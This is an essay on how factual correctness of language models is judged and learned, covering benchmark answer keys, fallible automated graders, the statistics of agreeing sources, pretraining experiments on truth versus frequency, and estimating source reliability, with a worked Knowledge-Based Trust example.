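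SAFE, a checker from 2024, also splits an answer into claims but looks for evidence with Google Search. It can therefore check subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover, but it may rely on worse sources. In May 2024, a search for bixonimania could have returned two blog posts and two preprints that appeared to support it. *FactAlign* (2024) followed SAFE's procedure but used Wikipedia instead of Google because of limited resources. Its count of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and its count of unsupported claims at 0.82. The choice of source made little difference to the totals in that test, though the two methods may have disagreed about particular claims.

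Current benchmarks rely on models to write part of the answer key as well. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of Google tests covering images, questions to be answered from memory, web search and documents given to the model. For the 2,104 memory questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro first drafted answers using a search tool. The team kept questions whose answers had a supporting Wikipedia page, and dropped any that at least one of five other models could answer without searching. Three human annotators then checked each answer on the web and looked for a Wikipedia page that confirmed it. They marked an answer as inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it, if they found no support, or if sources disagreed. A new annotator reviewed any correction.

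Gemini 2.5 Pro also grades the models' answers to these questions. Cheng and colleagues compared its grades with those of a panel of models from three companies, and the rankings were the same. This is good evidence that the grading doesn't favour Google's models much. The drafting of the questions could still favour them, since a question is more likely to be kept if Gemini can find the right page for it.

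For questions about images, human annotators write down the relevant facts, and a model judges whether an answer contradicts them. When this judge found a contradiction, human annotators agreed in only 63% of cases. In one published example, a model was asked what year a Mexican railway's locomotive "was introduced". The answer key gives 1949. The model answered that the locomotive's type dates from 1939 and that this engine was built in 1945, which the judge called a clear contradiction. But a type of locomotive, a single engine and its service on a particular railway can each begin in a different year, so it isn't obvious that the answer was wrong.

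### The regress reaches the graders

A developer who relies on a grader needs evidence that the grader is right. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tested a grader on claims about heart disease. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim against passages from the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims that GPT-4.1-mini refuted. Masimov and colleagues ran this several times with different ways of finding passages, and examined all 606 refutations from the initial checks.

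Only 284 of the refuted claims were real hallucinations. In 235 cases the claim agreed with the guidelines and the checker was wrong. Another 50 were correct according to some other source, and 37 followed a different version of the guideline. Anyone who trusted the checker would have counted about twice as many hallucinations as there were. The mistakes also affected the answers, since the rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 real errors left in the final texts.

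The checker was much better at recognising correct claims. A doctor reviewed 100 of the claims it had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five errors. Masimov and colleagues adjusted for how they had chosen the 100 and estimated that about 3% of all accepted claims were wrong. The errors were small, such as a heart rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170.

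Masimov and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 act as a second checker. The two models agreed on 74% of verdicts. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, so they also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.505, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. More worryingly, GPT-5.4 also refuted 113 of the 235 claims that the human audit had found to be consistent with the guidelines. Either the two models were making the same mistakes, or the human audit was sometimes wrong. A third checker could help to decide, but somebody would then have to check that one too.

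This is the same regress that reductionists face when they ask Bill about Alice and Carly about Bill. For example, *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) tests fact-checking methods partly on claims that FActScore labelled, so one checker's labels are used to grade another. The grading instructions in *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) tell a model to look for errors using reference material and "your own model knowledge". A judge that learned a falsehood from the same web pages as the model it is grading may well mark it correct.

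Although the regress shows that no key is certain, a key can still measure a model's errors as long as it contains far fewer errors than the model makes, and different ones. Suppose a key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions. If a model gets 400 wrong, the key's faulty answers hardly affect its score. If a model gets only 20 wrong, and its errors are unrelated to those in the key, about 49 of its answers won't match the key, and the model will be right in about 29 of those cases. So a key that was good enough for weak models becomes a poor guide to what strong ones get wrong. This is already a practical concern, because Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models can search the web.

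Errors that the answer key and the model share are harder to deal with, because scores don't reveal them. Cheng and colleagues require Wikipedia support because nearly all models have probably trained on Wikipedia. That makes sense for a test of how well models recall their training data. But if a Wikipedia page is wrong, a model that repeats the error is marked correct.

The regress does stop in some places. Feng's examples include income limits and filing deadlines, which are set by rules. An official rule establishes Oklahoma's income limit, whereas an atlas only reports a capital, so the grader only has to confirm that it has the right text and date. Similarly, Masimov and colleagues could settle what a guideline recommends by reading it, but not whether the recommendation is good for patients.

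People can also find errors in an answer key without knowing the right answer. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a legal benchmark whose key listed $8,200 of someone's property as protected from creditors, which was more than the maximum given elsewhere in the benchmark. At least one of the two amounts had to be wrong. In a tax benchmark, the program that calculated the answers left out an instruction that a certain amount can't fall below zero, and restoring it changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. People could check these errors by inspecting the instructions and the arithmetic, without taking anyone's word for them.

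### When good sources conflict or change

Most benchmarks drop questions on which sources conflict. This keeps the scores unambiguous, but developers learn nothing about how a model handles disputed questions. It would be better to keep some of them and record each answer with its source. For Nixon's retirement, the answer key could list both dates and accept a response that gives both and mentions the disagreement. It would be less clear whether to accept a response that states only one of the dates as fact, and a date that appears in neither source would be wrong.

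A grader also needs a label for claims it can neither verify nor refute. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial research, rechecks every claim that its grader refutes. If the evidence doesn't contradict the claim, the benchmark withdraws the refutation and usually counts the claim as unverified. Only refuted claims lose marks for factual errors. Under this rule, many of the cardiology checker's mistakes might have done no harm. FActScore, by contrast, gives the same label to claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims that it doesn't mention.

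When a fact can change, its answer needs a date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) identified the questions in five popular benchmarks from 2017 to 2023 whose answers change over time. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the answers to these questions were out of date. One answer key still listed China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. On 17% to 24% of the questions, depending on the benchmark, GPT-4o-mini gave a current answer that the old key would mark as wrong. These figures are approximate because the current answers came from an automatic search that was right about 90% of the time when people checked it.

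Outdated documents cause the same problem as outdated answer keys. BoolQ, one of the five benchmarks, supplies a passage with each question. When models were given the passage, their answers agreed less with current facts and more with the outdated key. Such an answer is grounded in the passage but false today, so a grader has to know whether the question is about the passage or the present.

Feng's solution is to define correctness relative to a context, so that an answer is correct if it equals the value for a given quantity, place, date and definition. "China" can be the right answer for 2020 and the wrong one for 2025, and a model that gives last year's income limit has made a different error from one that gives another state's. This works well for facts that change, but not for the chromosome count. Human cells had 46 chromosomes in 1950 too, yet an answer key from that year would have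 marked "46" as wrong. No rule for writing keys could have prevented that error, but if the key had cited the studies behind its answers, its editors would have known in 1956 which entries to correct.

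## Whether agreement among texts leads a model to the truth

A careful reader in 1950 who looked up the number of human chromosomes in ten textbooks would probably have found 48 in all of them, though the correct number is 46. A text-only model is in much the same position, because it can't look through a microscope and can only compare texts with each other. Comparison works well when true reports agree and false ones differ, because the true reports then outnumber any particular mistake. Default trust in a corpus is also safest under that condition. Comparison doesn't help when the false reports agree too, as they did in the chromosome example.

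### Three witnesses, or one witness three times

Suppose three sources answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and the two answers were equally likely beforehand. If the sources make their mistakes independently, all three are right in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% of cases, and all three are wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%. In the remaining cases they disagree. So when all three give the same answer, the probability that it is right is

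0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 0.93

If two of the three sources copied the third, all three always agree, and they are right 70% of the time. Their agreement leaves the probability that they are right at 0.70, and adding more copies wouldn't change it.

Independent agreement is even stronger evidence when a question has many possible wrong answers. If only two sources answer the yes-or-no question and they agree, they are right with probability 0.84. If the question instead has eleven possible answers, all equally likely beforehand, and mistakes are spread evenly over the ten wrong ones, two sources will seldom make the same mistake. When they agree, they are right with probability 0.98.

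Most real sources are somewhere between copying and independence. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), works out how much a second person's agreement adds to the first's. If X already believes a claim H, learning that Y believes it too multiplies the odds on H by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

A guru's blind follower believes whatever the guru believes. The follower is certain to agree whether a claim is true or false, so the agreement doesn't change the odds that the claim is true. The same holds for someone who accepts 80% of the guru's claims regardless of whether they are true. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". But if someone accepts 80% of the guru's true claims and only 40% of the false ones, their agreement doubles the odds. If 70% of the guru's claims are true, that raises the probability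 that a claim is true from 0.70 to 0.82.

Banchhor and her colleagues seem to have been non-discriminating reflectors of the bixonimania preprints. They would probably have cited the disease whether or not it existed, so their article added nothing to the evidence for it.

Jennifer Lackey has objected that people who rely on others often do so critically. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* discusses her objection using a logic exam taken by Anna, Beth and Chad, who are equally good at logic. Anna gives one answer, Beth gives another, and Chad copies Beth's. Chad's agreement seems to add a little support for Beth's answer if he first checked her working, or at least considered whether she was reliable, but it adds none if he would have copied anything. Barnett proposes that a second opinion adds nothing when anyone who knew the first could have predicted the second with certainty.

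David Coady (not the Coady who wrote *Testimony*) rejects Goldman's principle more directly in *When experts disagree*. He thinks that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing. He expects the principle's failure to matter for rumours. Goldman's formula does allow repetition to count as evidence if people are less likely to repeat false claims than true ones. For web pages, this depends on how many people check a claim before they post it, and probably most don't.

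### Mistakes in common without copying

Sources can also share a mistake without copying each other. Barnett imagines that millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, while Dawn judges it by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn thinks a chicken is female and the millions think it's male, an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely. Each of the millions looked at the chicken, but they all used the same method, so they all make the same mistakes.

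The classic argument for trusting majorities is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that a secret ballot isn't enough to make errors independent, because voters usually share evidence and ways of thinking. When the shared evidence is misleading, most voters may be wrong, and adding voters then makes a wrong majority more likely.

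Dietrich and List make this point about juries in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Condorcet's theorem assumes that the jurors' votes are connected only by whether the defendant is guilty. In a real trial, the votes are also connected by the evidence, which every juror has heard. If shared evidence points to the correct verdict in nine trials out of ten, and jurors follow it, even a jury of a million is right only nine times out of ten. Similarly, the textbook writers of 1950 may have read the research carefully and separately, but they relied on the same few counts.

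### A model as a vote counter

Pretraining rewards a model for matching how often each continuation occurs in its training text. If 60% of the pages about a battle give one year and 40% give another, a model that has learned these frequencies assigns the years probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Its output then depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 it picks each year as often as its probability suggests. At temperature 0 it always picks the more probable one, which amounts to a majority vote among the pages.

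*Transcendence* (2024) proved that a low temperature can make a model more accurate than its source. In the simplest case, the source is a single expert who is usually right but sometimes answers at random. The right answer is still the most common one, so a model that always picks the most common answer avoids the expert's errors.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the idea with many sources. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, so that the model couldn't have learned them earlier, and gave each simulated expert a version with random errors. Each expert then wrote paragraphs for the training data. With 100 experts who each got only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1 it did little better than a single expert. The right answer to a question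 is usually the most common one, because about 20 experts give it while the 80 who are wrong mostly disagree with each other.

Abreu and colleagues point out that, in reality, people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it. A model can still do well if people write mainly about what they know. In a second simulation, each expert knew at most a tenth of the facts, and the model became highly accurate once there were enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects. On the web, dermatologists and people selling eye creams both write more about eyelids than most people do, so writing a lot about a subject isn't always a sign of knowing it.

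### When right and wrong answers are equally common

In these experiments, the models favoured the right answer because it was the most common. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, made right and wrong answers equally common to test whether training favours the truth for any other reason. The main corpus contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version the errors were random, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In another they followed a consistent false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on these corpora, four times at each size.

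Researchers usually test such models by comparing the right answer with one wrong answer, which is misleading when there are several possible wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 50% and five wrong ones 10% each. The right answer easily beats any single wrong one, although the model gives truth and error equal weight overall. Krestnikov therefore compared the right answer with every wrong answer the error generator could have produced:

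share = P(right) / [P(right) + total P(all possible wrong answers)]

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its corpus scores exactly 50%.

With random errors, the right answer's share was 59.0% in models with 86 million parameters, or weights. The share would have been 77.6% if the right answer had been compared only with the wrong answer that appeared in the corpus. On a second corpus, in which each problem had either right or wrong solutions, the share was 59.4%. Smaller models showed no preference for the right answer on the main corpus, with shares from 18.6% to 44.1%. Their shares are probably too low, because very small models assign some probability to answers that were not in their training data. On a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave the right answer a share of only 64.1% even after training with no wrong answers. The 86-million-parameter model scored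 99.7% on that test.

Models of every size showed no preference for true solutions over false ones that followed a consistent rule. They ranked the true solution higher in 43.5% to 48.8% of pairs, slightly below half mainly because the false solutions were shorter. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%. When the false rule was more common than the true one, the models preferred it. On the second corpus, when 80% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model ranked the false solution higher in 90% of pairs.

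The one exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution. The right answer had the larger share at every model size, including 55.6% in the largest of these models. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, but it would be wrong to conclude that every consistent error goes unfiltered.

A further experiment used models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Each wrong answer came from adding one of ten fixed amounts to a product, with the amount determined by the last digit of a number in the problem. The errors looked varied, but a model could learn to predict them. The right answer's share fell to between 43% and 45%, compared with 54% to 57% for random errors and about 50% for a single consistent rule.

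This doesn't show that the models came to prefer the false system. At 474 million parameters, the right answer still got 65% of the probability split between it and the wrong answer used for each problem. A model could produce both results by giving about 43% of its probability to the right answer, 24% to the expected wrong one and 33% to other wrong ones. Such a model might have shifted towards the false answers or merely become less sure of its arithmetic. Krestnikov can't tell which, because the saved results don't include the absolute probabilities and the models' weights are gone.

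The paper's title reflects an explanation that Krestnikov still finds plausible but no longer claims to have demonstrated. The first version argued that models favour truth because a correct system is easier to compress. One rule covers all the right answers, whereas a messy set of errors takes more information to store. In the main experiment supporting this, replacing one false rule with two raised the proportion of pairs in which the right answer was more probable than the wrong one from 47% to 79%. But the right answer's share of the probability, measured against all the possible wrong answers, barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The model had only divided the same probability between two wrong answers, so Krestnikov withdrew the experiment as evidence.

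A test with false rules of increasing length failed for much the same reason. Krestnikov no longer claims that models prefer the truth more strongly when the false rule is longer, that they prefer consistent errors to the truth, or that the preference for truth appears at every size. The paper still presents compression as the motivation for the experiments and as one way to interpret the results, but the experiments don't measure it.

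### Arithmetic and altered encyclopaedias

Arithmetic is a limited substitute for testimony, because a model that has learned to multiply can work out the answer to a problem it has never seen. Thousands of other problems therefore support the right answer. No other facts support the right date for Adam Kalai's birthday in this way. If one page gives the right date and another gives a wrong one, the model has no rule for choosing between them. The 59% figure is therefore of little use for isolated facts, for which the number of independent reports matters more.

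Many claims are easier to check against other facts than a birthday is. A false date for a battle may conflict with the dates of the king who fought it, and the bixonimania preprint's account of blue light conflicted with ordinary optics. Krestnikov's main corpora allowed little of this cross-checking, so they may make consistent errors look more robust than they are in a real corpus. When Krestnikov added checks that linked the false rules to other kinds of problem, the right answer scored better than the wrong one in 60% to 71% of pairs. That is encouraging, but only the less reliable pairwise measure is available for this experiment.

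Krestnikov also altered 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia, which are closer to testimony. In one version, a program replaced each name with a random name of the same type. In the other, it made the same replacement everywhere, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models again showed no preference for the original text over the consistent replacement. The random version gave no usable result because there were too many possible false paragraphs to add up.

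These paragraphs are very different from false testimony, since nobody believed them, had a motive to write them or copied them from someone else. The replacements can even produce a true sentence, as when "Paris is the capital of France" becomes "Tokyo is the capital of Japan". The models are also all far smaller than commercial ones, about which Krestnikov makes no claims. But the experiments do show that next-word training doesn't automatically filter out a falsehood that is consistent and as common as the truth.

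### What "true" means inside a model

As a model processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers have found that a simple classifier can often tell from these whether the sentence is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes this signal as "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data". If that description is right, the signal doesn't show that the model has found a way to truth other than counting texts.

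They also propose a reason the signal would develop. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, a model can predict text better by tracking whether the statements so far are true or false. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say the Earth is flat.

Their evidence that real text has this pattern is weak. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labeled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so if an article accurately reports that a minister did not resign, the resignation is labeled "certain-false".

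The experiments are more convincing. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a tiny model on pairs of statements that were either both true or both random, where "true" meant the usual answer for that subject. The model learned the usual answers within about 1,000 batches of training data, but its hidden states didn't clearly separate true pairs from false ones until about 7,500 batches.

Their simplified version of the model shows how this can work. Given "The capital of France is", the model retrieves the memorised answer "Paris". If the next word in the text is "Paris", the retrieved and observed answers largely cancel out. If it is "Rome", they don't, and the mismatch lowers the model's confidence in its usual answer for the next subject.

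A similar effect appears in Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text. After two false sentences, it assigned the right answer in a third sentence a probability about 4.6 times lower than after two true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues then adjusted the model's hidden states along the direction that separates true from false, which tended to make the right answer more likely again. They don't claim that large models use exactly the same mechanism as their small one.

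If the signal that separates true statements from false ones in a model tracks agreement among its training texts, it can't correct an error that most of those texts share. In a model trained on texts from 1950, the signal would classify "humans have 48 chromosomes" as true and the correct number, 46, as false.

The signal also varies with the kind of claim. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that it appears in a model's early layers for facts but builds up through the late layers for arithmetic, and that instructions in the prompt change it. When a claim required counting over a list of more than two items, a classifier trained on simpler claims did no better than chance. So a developer would need to test such a classifier on each kind of claim before using it to detect hallucinations.

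### Between true and plausible

A September 2026 study by Wen, Wu and colleagues, *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found that a model's ability to tell true claims from false ones can also come and go during pretraining. The researchers tested saved versions of two families of open models, OLMo3 and Apertus, from different points in their training. They first showed each version some claims that were obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. Then they asked about surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles.

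A model could answer the first group correctly by judging either what is true or what sounds true, but it could answer the second correctly only by judging what is true. Accuracy on the second group rose and fell repeatedly as training continued.

A related test used example sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, to check whether the model would do the next sum or just continue the sequence. OLMo3-32B's score fell from 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training to 0% after 2.19 trillion, then rose to 82% after 2.21 trillion.

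Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Scores on ten ordinary benchmarks stayed stable over the same period, so the models weren't getting worse in general. A single further step of training hardly changed the results. Larger models succeeded more often, but their results swung similarly on harder tasks. Wen and colleagues suspect that shallow and more general ways of answering compete for the model's limited capacity, and that recent training data affects which one the model uses.

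The models probably did not keep forgetting and relearning the facts about Mercury. The examples in the prompt cue them to go by plausibility, and how readily they do so probably changes. This still matters for hallucination, because a user's question can contain similar cues. A developer who tests only the final version of a model, on ordinary questions, could miss the problem.

### Shared mistakes and copied text

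Tony Coady's argument that speakers of a learnable language must often be right does little to rule out shared mistakes. Krestnikov's false solutions used words and symbols with their normal meanings, and the models fitted a consistent false rule about as well as the true one.

Adding more text of the same kind doesn't correct a misconception that the texts share. If a model had been trained in 1957 on everything in print, its data would have contained the old chromosome count far more often than Tjio and Levan's new one, and a majority vote would have chosen the old one. The new count deserved more weight than its frequency in print would have given it, because it came from better slides rather than from other textbooks. An anti-reductionist could treat it as a defeater for the older books, but a method that only counts texts would count it as one more vote for a minority view.

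Copying can make a claim from one source seem to come from many. The blog posts, preprints and journal article that presented bixonimania as real all went back to one team, but their wording differed, so deleting identical pages wouldn't have left just one of them. Chatbots can make this worse, because people publish their answers and developers may then train new models on them. If ten thousand pages repeated Copilot's description of the disease, Barnett's test would count them as one opinion, since anyone who had read that description could have predicted what the pages said.

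Copied claims can be true. Smithsonian magazine's account of the hoax drew on the report in *Nature*, and it was right because that report relied on Osmanovic Thunström, who had invented the disease. The false and the true accounts of bixonimania both came from her team, and the number of pages repeating each one didn't show which to believe. To weigh them properly, a model would have to connect each claim with its origin, which plain text often doesn't record.

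## Whether a model can remember where its claims came from

People often remember a fact and forget its source. In an example from Alvin Goldman, Sally read in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for people. She still believes it, but she has forgotten where she read it and has seen no other evidence for or against it. Goldman thinks her belief is still justified. In a second version, the forgotten source is the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. In both versions, Sally thinks she learned most of what she remembers from decent sources. Goldman thinks her belief in the second version is unjustified, even if broccoli really is good for people.

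If someone asked Sally about broccoli, she would give the same answer with the same confidence in both versions, and could say nothing to support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* calls Goldman's theory historical, because how Sally acquired her belief still affects whether it is justified. On his view, a reliable memory preserves whatever justification a belief had but can't add any. Time-slice theories hold that only Sally's present state matters. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee think that seeming to remember something gives a person some reason to believe it, and that knowing she is generally careful supports her belief even if she has forgotten its origin. Sally has these reasons in both versions, so on their view she is equally justified in both.

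Dogramaci (2015), in *Forget and Forgive*, discusses Joe, who has a belief about the health benefits of coffee and no reason to revise it. If the belief is irrational, Joe must either keep it or change his mind for no reason. Egeland (2020), in *Against overconfidence*, also ties justification to what the believer can access, and argues that this view can explain why people remain justified after they forget good evidence.

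A model that makes a claim from memory is in much the same position as Sally. Goldman's view is useful to the model's developer, who can still see the newspaper and the tabloid and can leave the tabloid out of the training data. It doesn't help a user who sees only the sentence about broccoli. Feldman and Conee's point about careful people is more useful to that user. If a model has answered 95 of 100 test questions on nutrition correctly, the user has some reason to believe its next answer on the subject. But this record covers everything the model learned about nutrition, so it can't show whether a particular answer came from the newspaper or the tabloid.

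Developers could try to preserve more than this. They might want a model to learn more from good sources than from bad ones, to name a source when a user asks, or to give answers that other people can trace back to the training text. Achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others. Sally may have believed the article because it was in the *Times*, even though she can't name the paper now. A friend might still work out where she read it by looking through her old magazines and newspapers.

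### Sources with a track record

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested whether a model could learn from its training data which of two sources to follow. They invented 60 chatbots, each with its own task, and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included descriptions with no outlet attached, each of which matched one outlet's version. The researchers controlled the share that matched each outlet. In one condition, 75% matched TechNews and 25% matched BusinessNews. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, on this data and then asked it what the other 20 chatbots did.

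GPT-3 gave TechNews's version 98% of the time when TechNews had always been right, 100% when it had been right 90% of the time, 92% when it had been right 75% of the time, and 60% when the outlets were equally reliable. Following TechNews so often in the 75% condition was sensible, because a model that always gave TechNews's version would be right 75% of the time, while one that followed each outlet in proportion to its reliability would be right only 62.5% of the time.

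GPT-3 only had to recall a description in this test. Berglund and colleagues also tried to make it act on the more reliable outlet's description, but their early results were inconclusive. An outlet counted as reliable only in the sense that it agreed with the rest of the training data. If the unattributed descriptions had all been false, GPT-3 would presumably have learned to follow whichever outlet repeated them.

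GPT-3 might have learned both outlets' versions equally well and chosen between them only when it answered. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) trained models in two stages to test whether a source's record affects how much a model later learns from it. Their main model was the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, and their data had six questions about each of 4,000 famous people. They replaced the people's names with meaningless aliases. In a definition such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", "xyz" was the alias for Cleopatra and "qwerty" was a random tag that stood for the source.

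In the first stage, definitions with one tag were always right. If one of them linked the alias xyz to Cleopatra, the training answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions with another tag were always wrong, so if one linked abc to Socrates, the training answers about abc were false of Socrates. The second stage contained only new definitions for new aliases, with no questions or answers. Only the tags indicated which of these definitions were reliable, and nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently.

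Yet when the researchers asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those whose definitions carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. It was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. They found the same effect in three other families of models, and among the Pythia models it first became noticeable at one billion parameters.

The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the model didn't distinguish between them. When one was right 95% of the time and the other 5%, the model absorbed the reliable tag's rare mistakes more than the unreliable tag's rare truths. People may likewise absorb a respected medical journal's rare mistakes, and *Cureus*'s article on dark circles is an example of the risk.

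The second stage also included definitions with a tag the model had never seen before. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with this new tag than with the one that had always been right. If it had simply learned to trust one tag and distrust the other, its performance with the new tag should have fallen somewhere in between. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain this. When they trained the model on both stages' data together, it did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

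They also trained a simple classifier to identify which tag had defined the alias, using the model's hidden states as it answered a question. The classifier failed with the standard word order, in which the tag came before the alias, but succeeded when the order was reversed. The failure is only some evidence that the information was missing, because a classifier can miss information that is present. But it suggests that a model can learn more from a good source without being able to identify that source when it answers. The model would then be like Sally if she had believed a claim because of the *Times*'s reputation and later forgotten that she had read it there.

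The way training changes the weights may explain this result. Each example pushes the weights in the direction that makes that example easier to predict. After the first stage, the push from a new definition was closer in direction to the push from correct answers about its alias when the definition had the reliable tag than when it had the unreliable one. Learning a definition with the reliable tag therefore also improved the answers. The researchers don't know what causes this alignment. Their data were also highly artificial, and they say that repeating the experiment with real training data is an important next step.

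### Web addresses in pretraining

Web pages already have something like a source tag in their addresses. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of pretraining. They left it out of the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained on 160 billion tokens, matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens across ten benchmarks, mostly of common sense and general knowledge.

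The finished model also performed differently when an address appeared in the prompt. On one set of commonsense questions, it scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with 4chan's, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. It had evidently learned what kind of text each site tends to contain. But a model can learn to imitate a trivia site without giving its claims more weight than 4chan's when the two disagree.

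Gao and colleagues also tried replacing the addresses with random strings, which worked just as well. This shows that the model didn't need to recognise a name like Wikipedia, but it could still have learned each site's reliability, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags were random strings too. A more informative test used short topic labels written by another model, such as "technology leader biography". The average score was 56.6 with topic labels, 56.7 with addresses and 55.7 with no labels. A topic label gives no information about who wrote a page, so the saving may come mainly from sorting pages into groups. The model could still learn that some groups are more useful than others, as Gao and colleagues suggest, but this isn't the same as learning which sources are right.

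In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion. But the benefit appeared only when the test prompts included five worked examples. Broad topic labels and rounded quality scores gave no clear benefit. Fan and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' recipe, possibly because they used different data and tests.

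A follow-up study, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that topic labels did help once they were specific enough. With these labels, a model needed 80 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. With finely graded quality scores or web addresses, it needed only 60 billion. The scores rated how educational a page was, not how accurate. The website's name alone helped less than the full address, which often reveals the topic too. Even five blank labels produced part of the gain, although they were identical on every page and so gave no information about it.

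The savings are useful but weak evidence that models learn whom to believe. These studies measured average performance on general benchmarks. Unlike Berglund and colleagues, who used invented news outlets, they didn't test which source a model follows when two contradict each other.

### Working out reliability and truth together

A developer could estimate which sites are reliable before training and give those sites more weight, instead of hoping that the model will learn which ones to trust. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, 2015) describes a way to estimate the reliability of sites and the truth of their claims together, so the developer doesn't have to start from a set of known facts. The researchers applied it to 2.8 billion claims that programs had extracted from the web, and estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages. The basic calculation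 assumes that the programs read every page correctly, but they often make mistakes, so the full method also estimates whether a page really makes each claim.

It starts with a guess at each site's reliability, *r*. If a question has one right answer and *n* equally likely wrong ones, the site gets a weight of

w = n × r / (1 − r)

This is how many times likelier the site is to give an answer if that answer is true than if it is false. The calculation then repeats two steps:

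1. Judge the answers. An answer's score is the product of the weights of all the sites that give it, or 1 if no site does. Its probability is its score divided by the total score of all possible answers to that question.
2. Judge the sites. A site's new reliability is the average probability of the answers it gave.

Suppose three history sites give dates for four battles. Each battle could have happened in any of eleven years, so *n* is 10. Every site starts with a reliability of 0.80.

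| Site | Battle 1 | Battle 2 | Battle 3 | Battle 4 | Reliability after round 1 | Reliability after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1402 | 1415 | 1431 | 1450 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| B | 1402 | 1415 | 1436 | 1453 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| C | 1407 | 1419 | 1431 | 1458 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

In the first round, each site has a weight of 10 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 40. For the first battle, 1402 scores 40 × 40 = 1,600 because two sites give it. The year 1407 scores 40, and the other nine years score 1 each. The probability of 1402 is therefore 1,600 / 1,649, or 0.97. The majority's year also has a probability of 0.97 for the second and third battles. For the fourth battle, all three sites disagree, so each of their years has a probability of 40 / 128, or 0.31. Site A's new reliability is the average of 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.31, which is about 0.81. Sites B and C get lower reliabilities because B was in the minority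 once and C twice.

In the second round, the weights are about 41.5 for A, 13.2 for B and 5.0 for C. The probability that the fourth battle took place in 1450 is now 41.5 / (41.5 + 13.2 + 5.0 + 8), or 0.61. Only site A gives that year, and a simple vote would have left a three-way tie, but A's answer is the most probable because of the site's record on the other battles.

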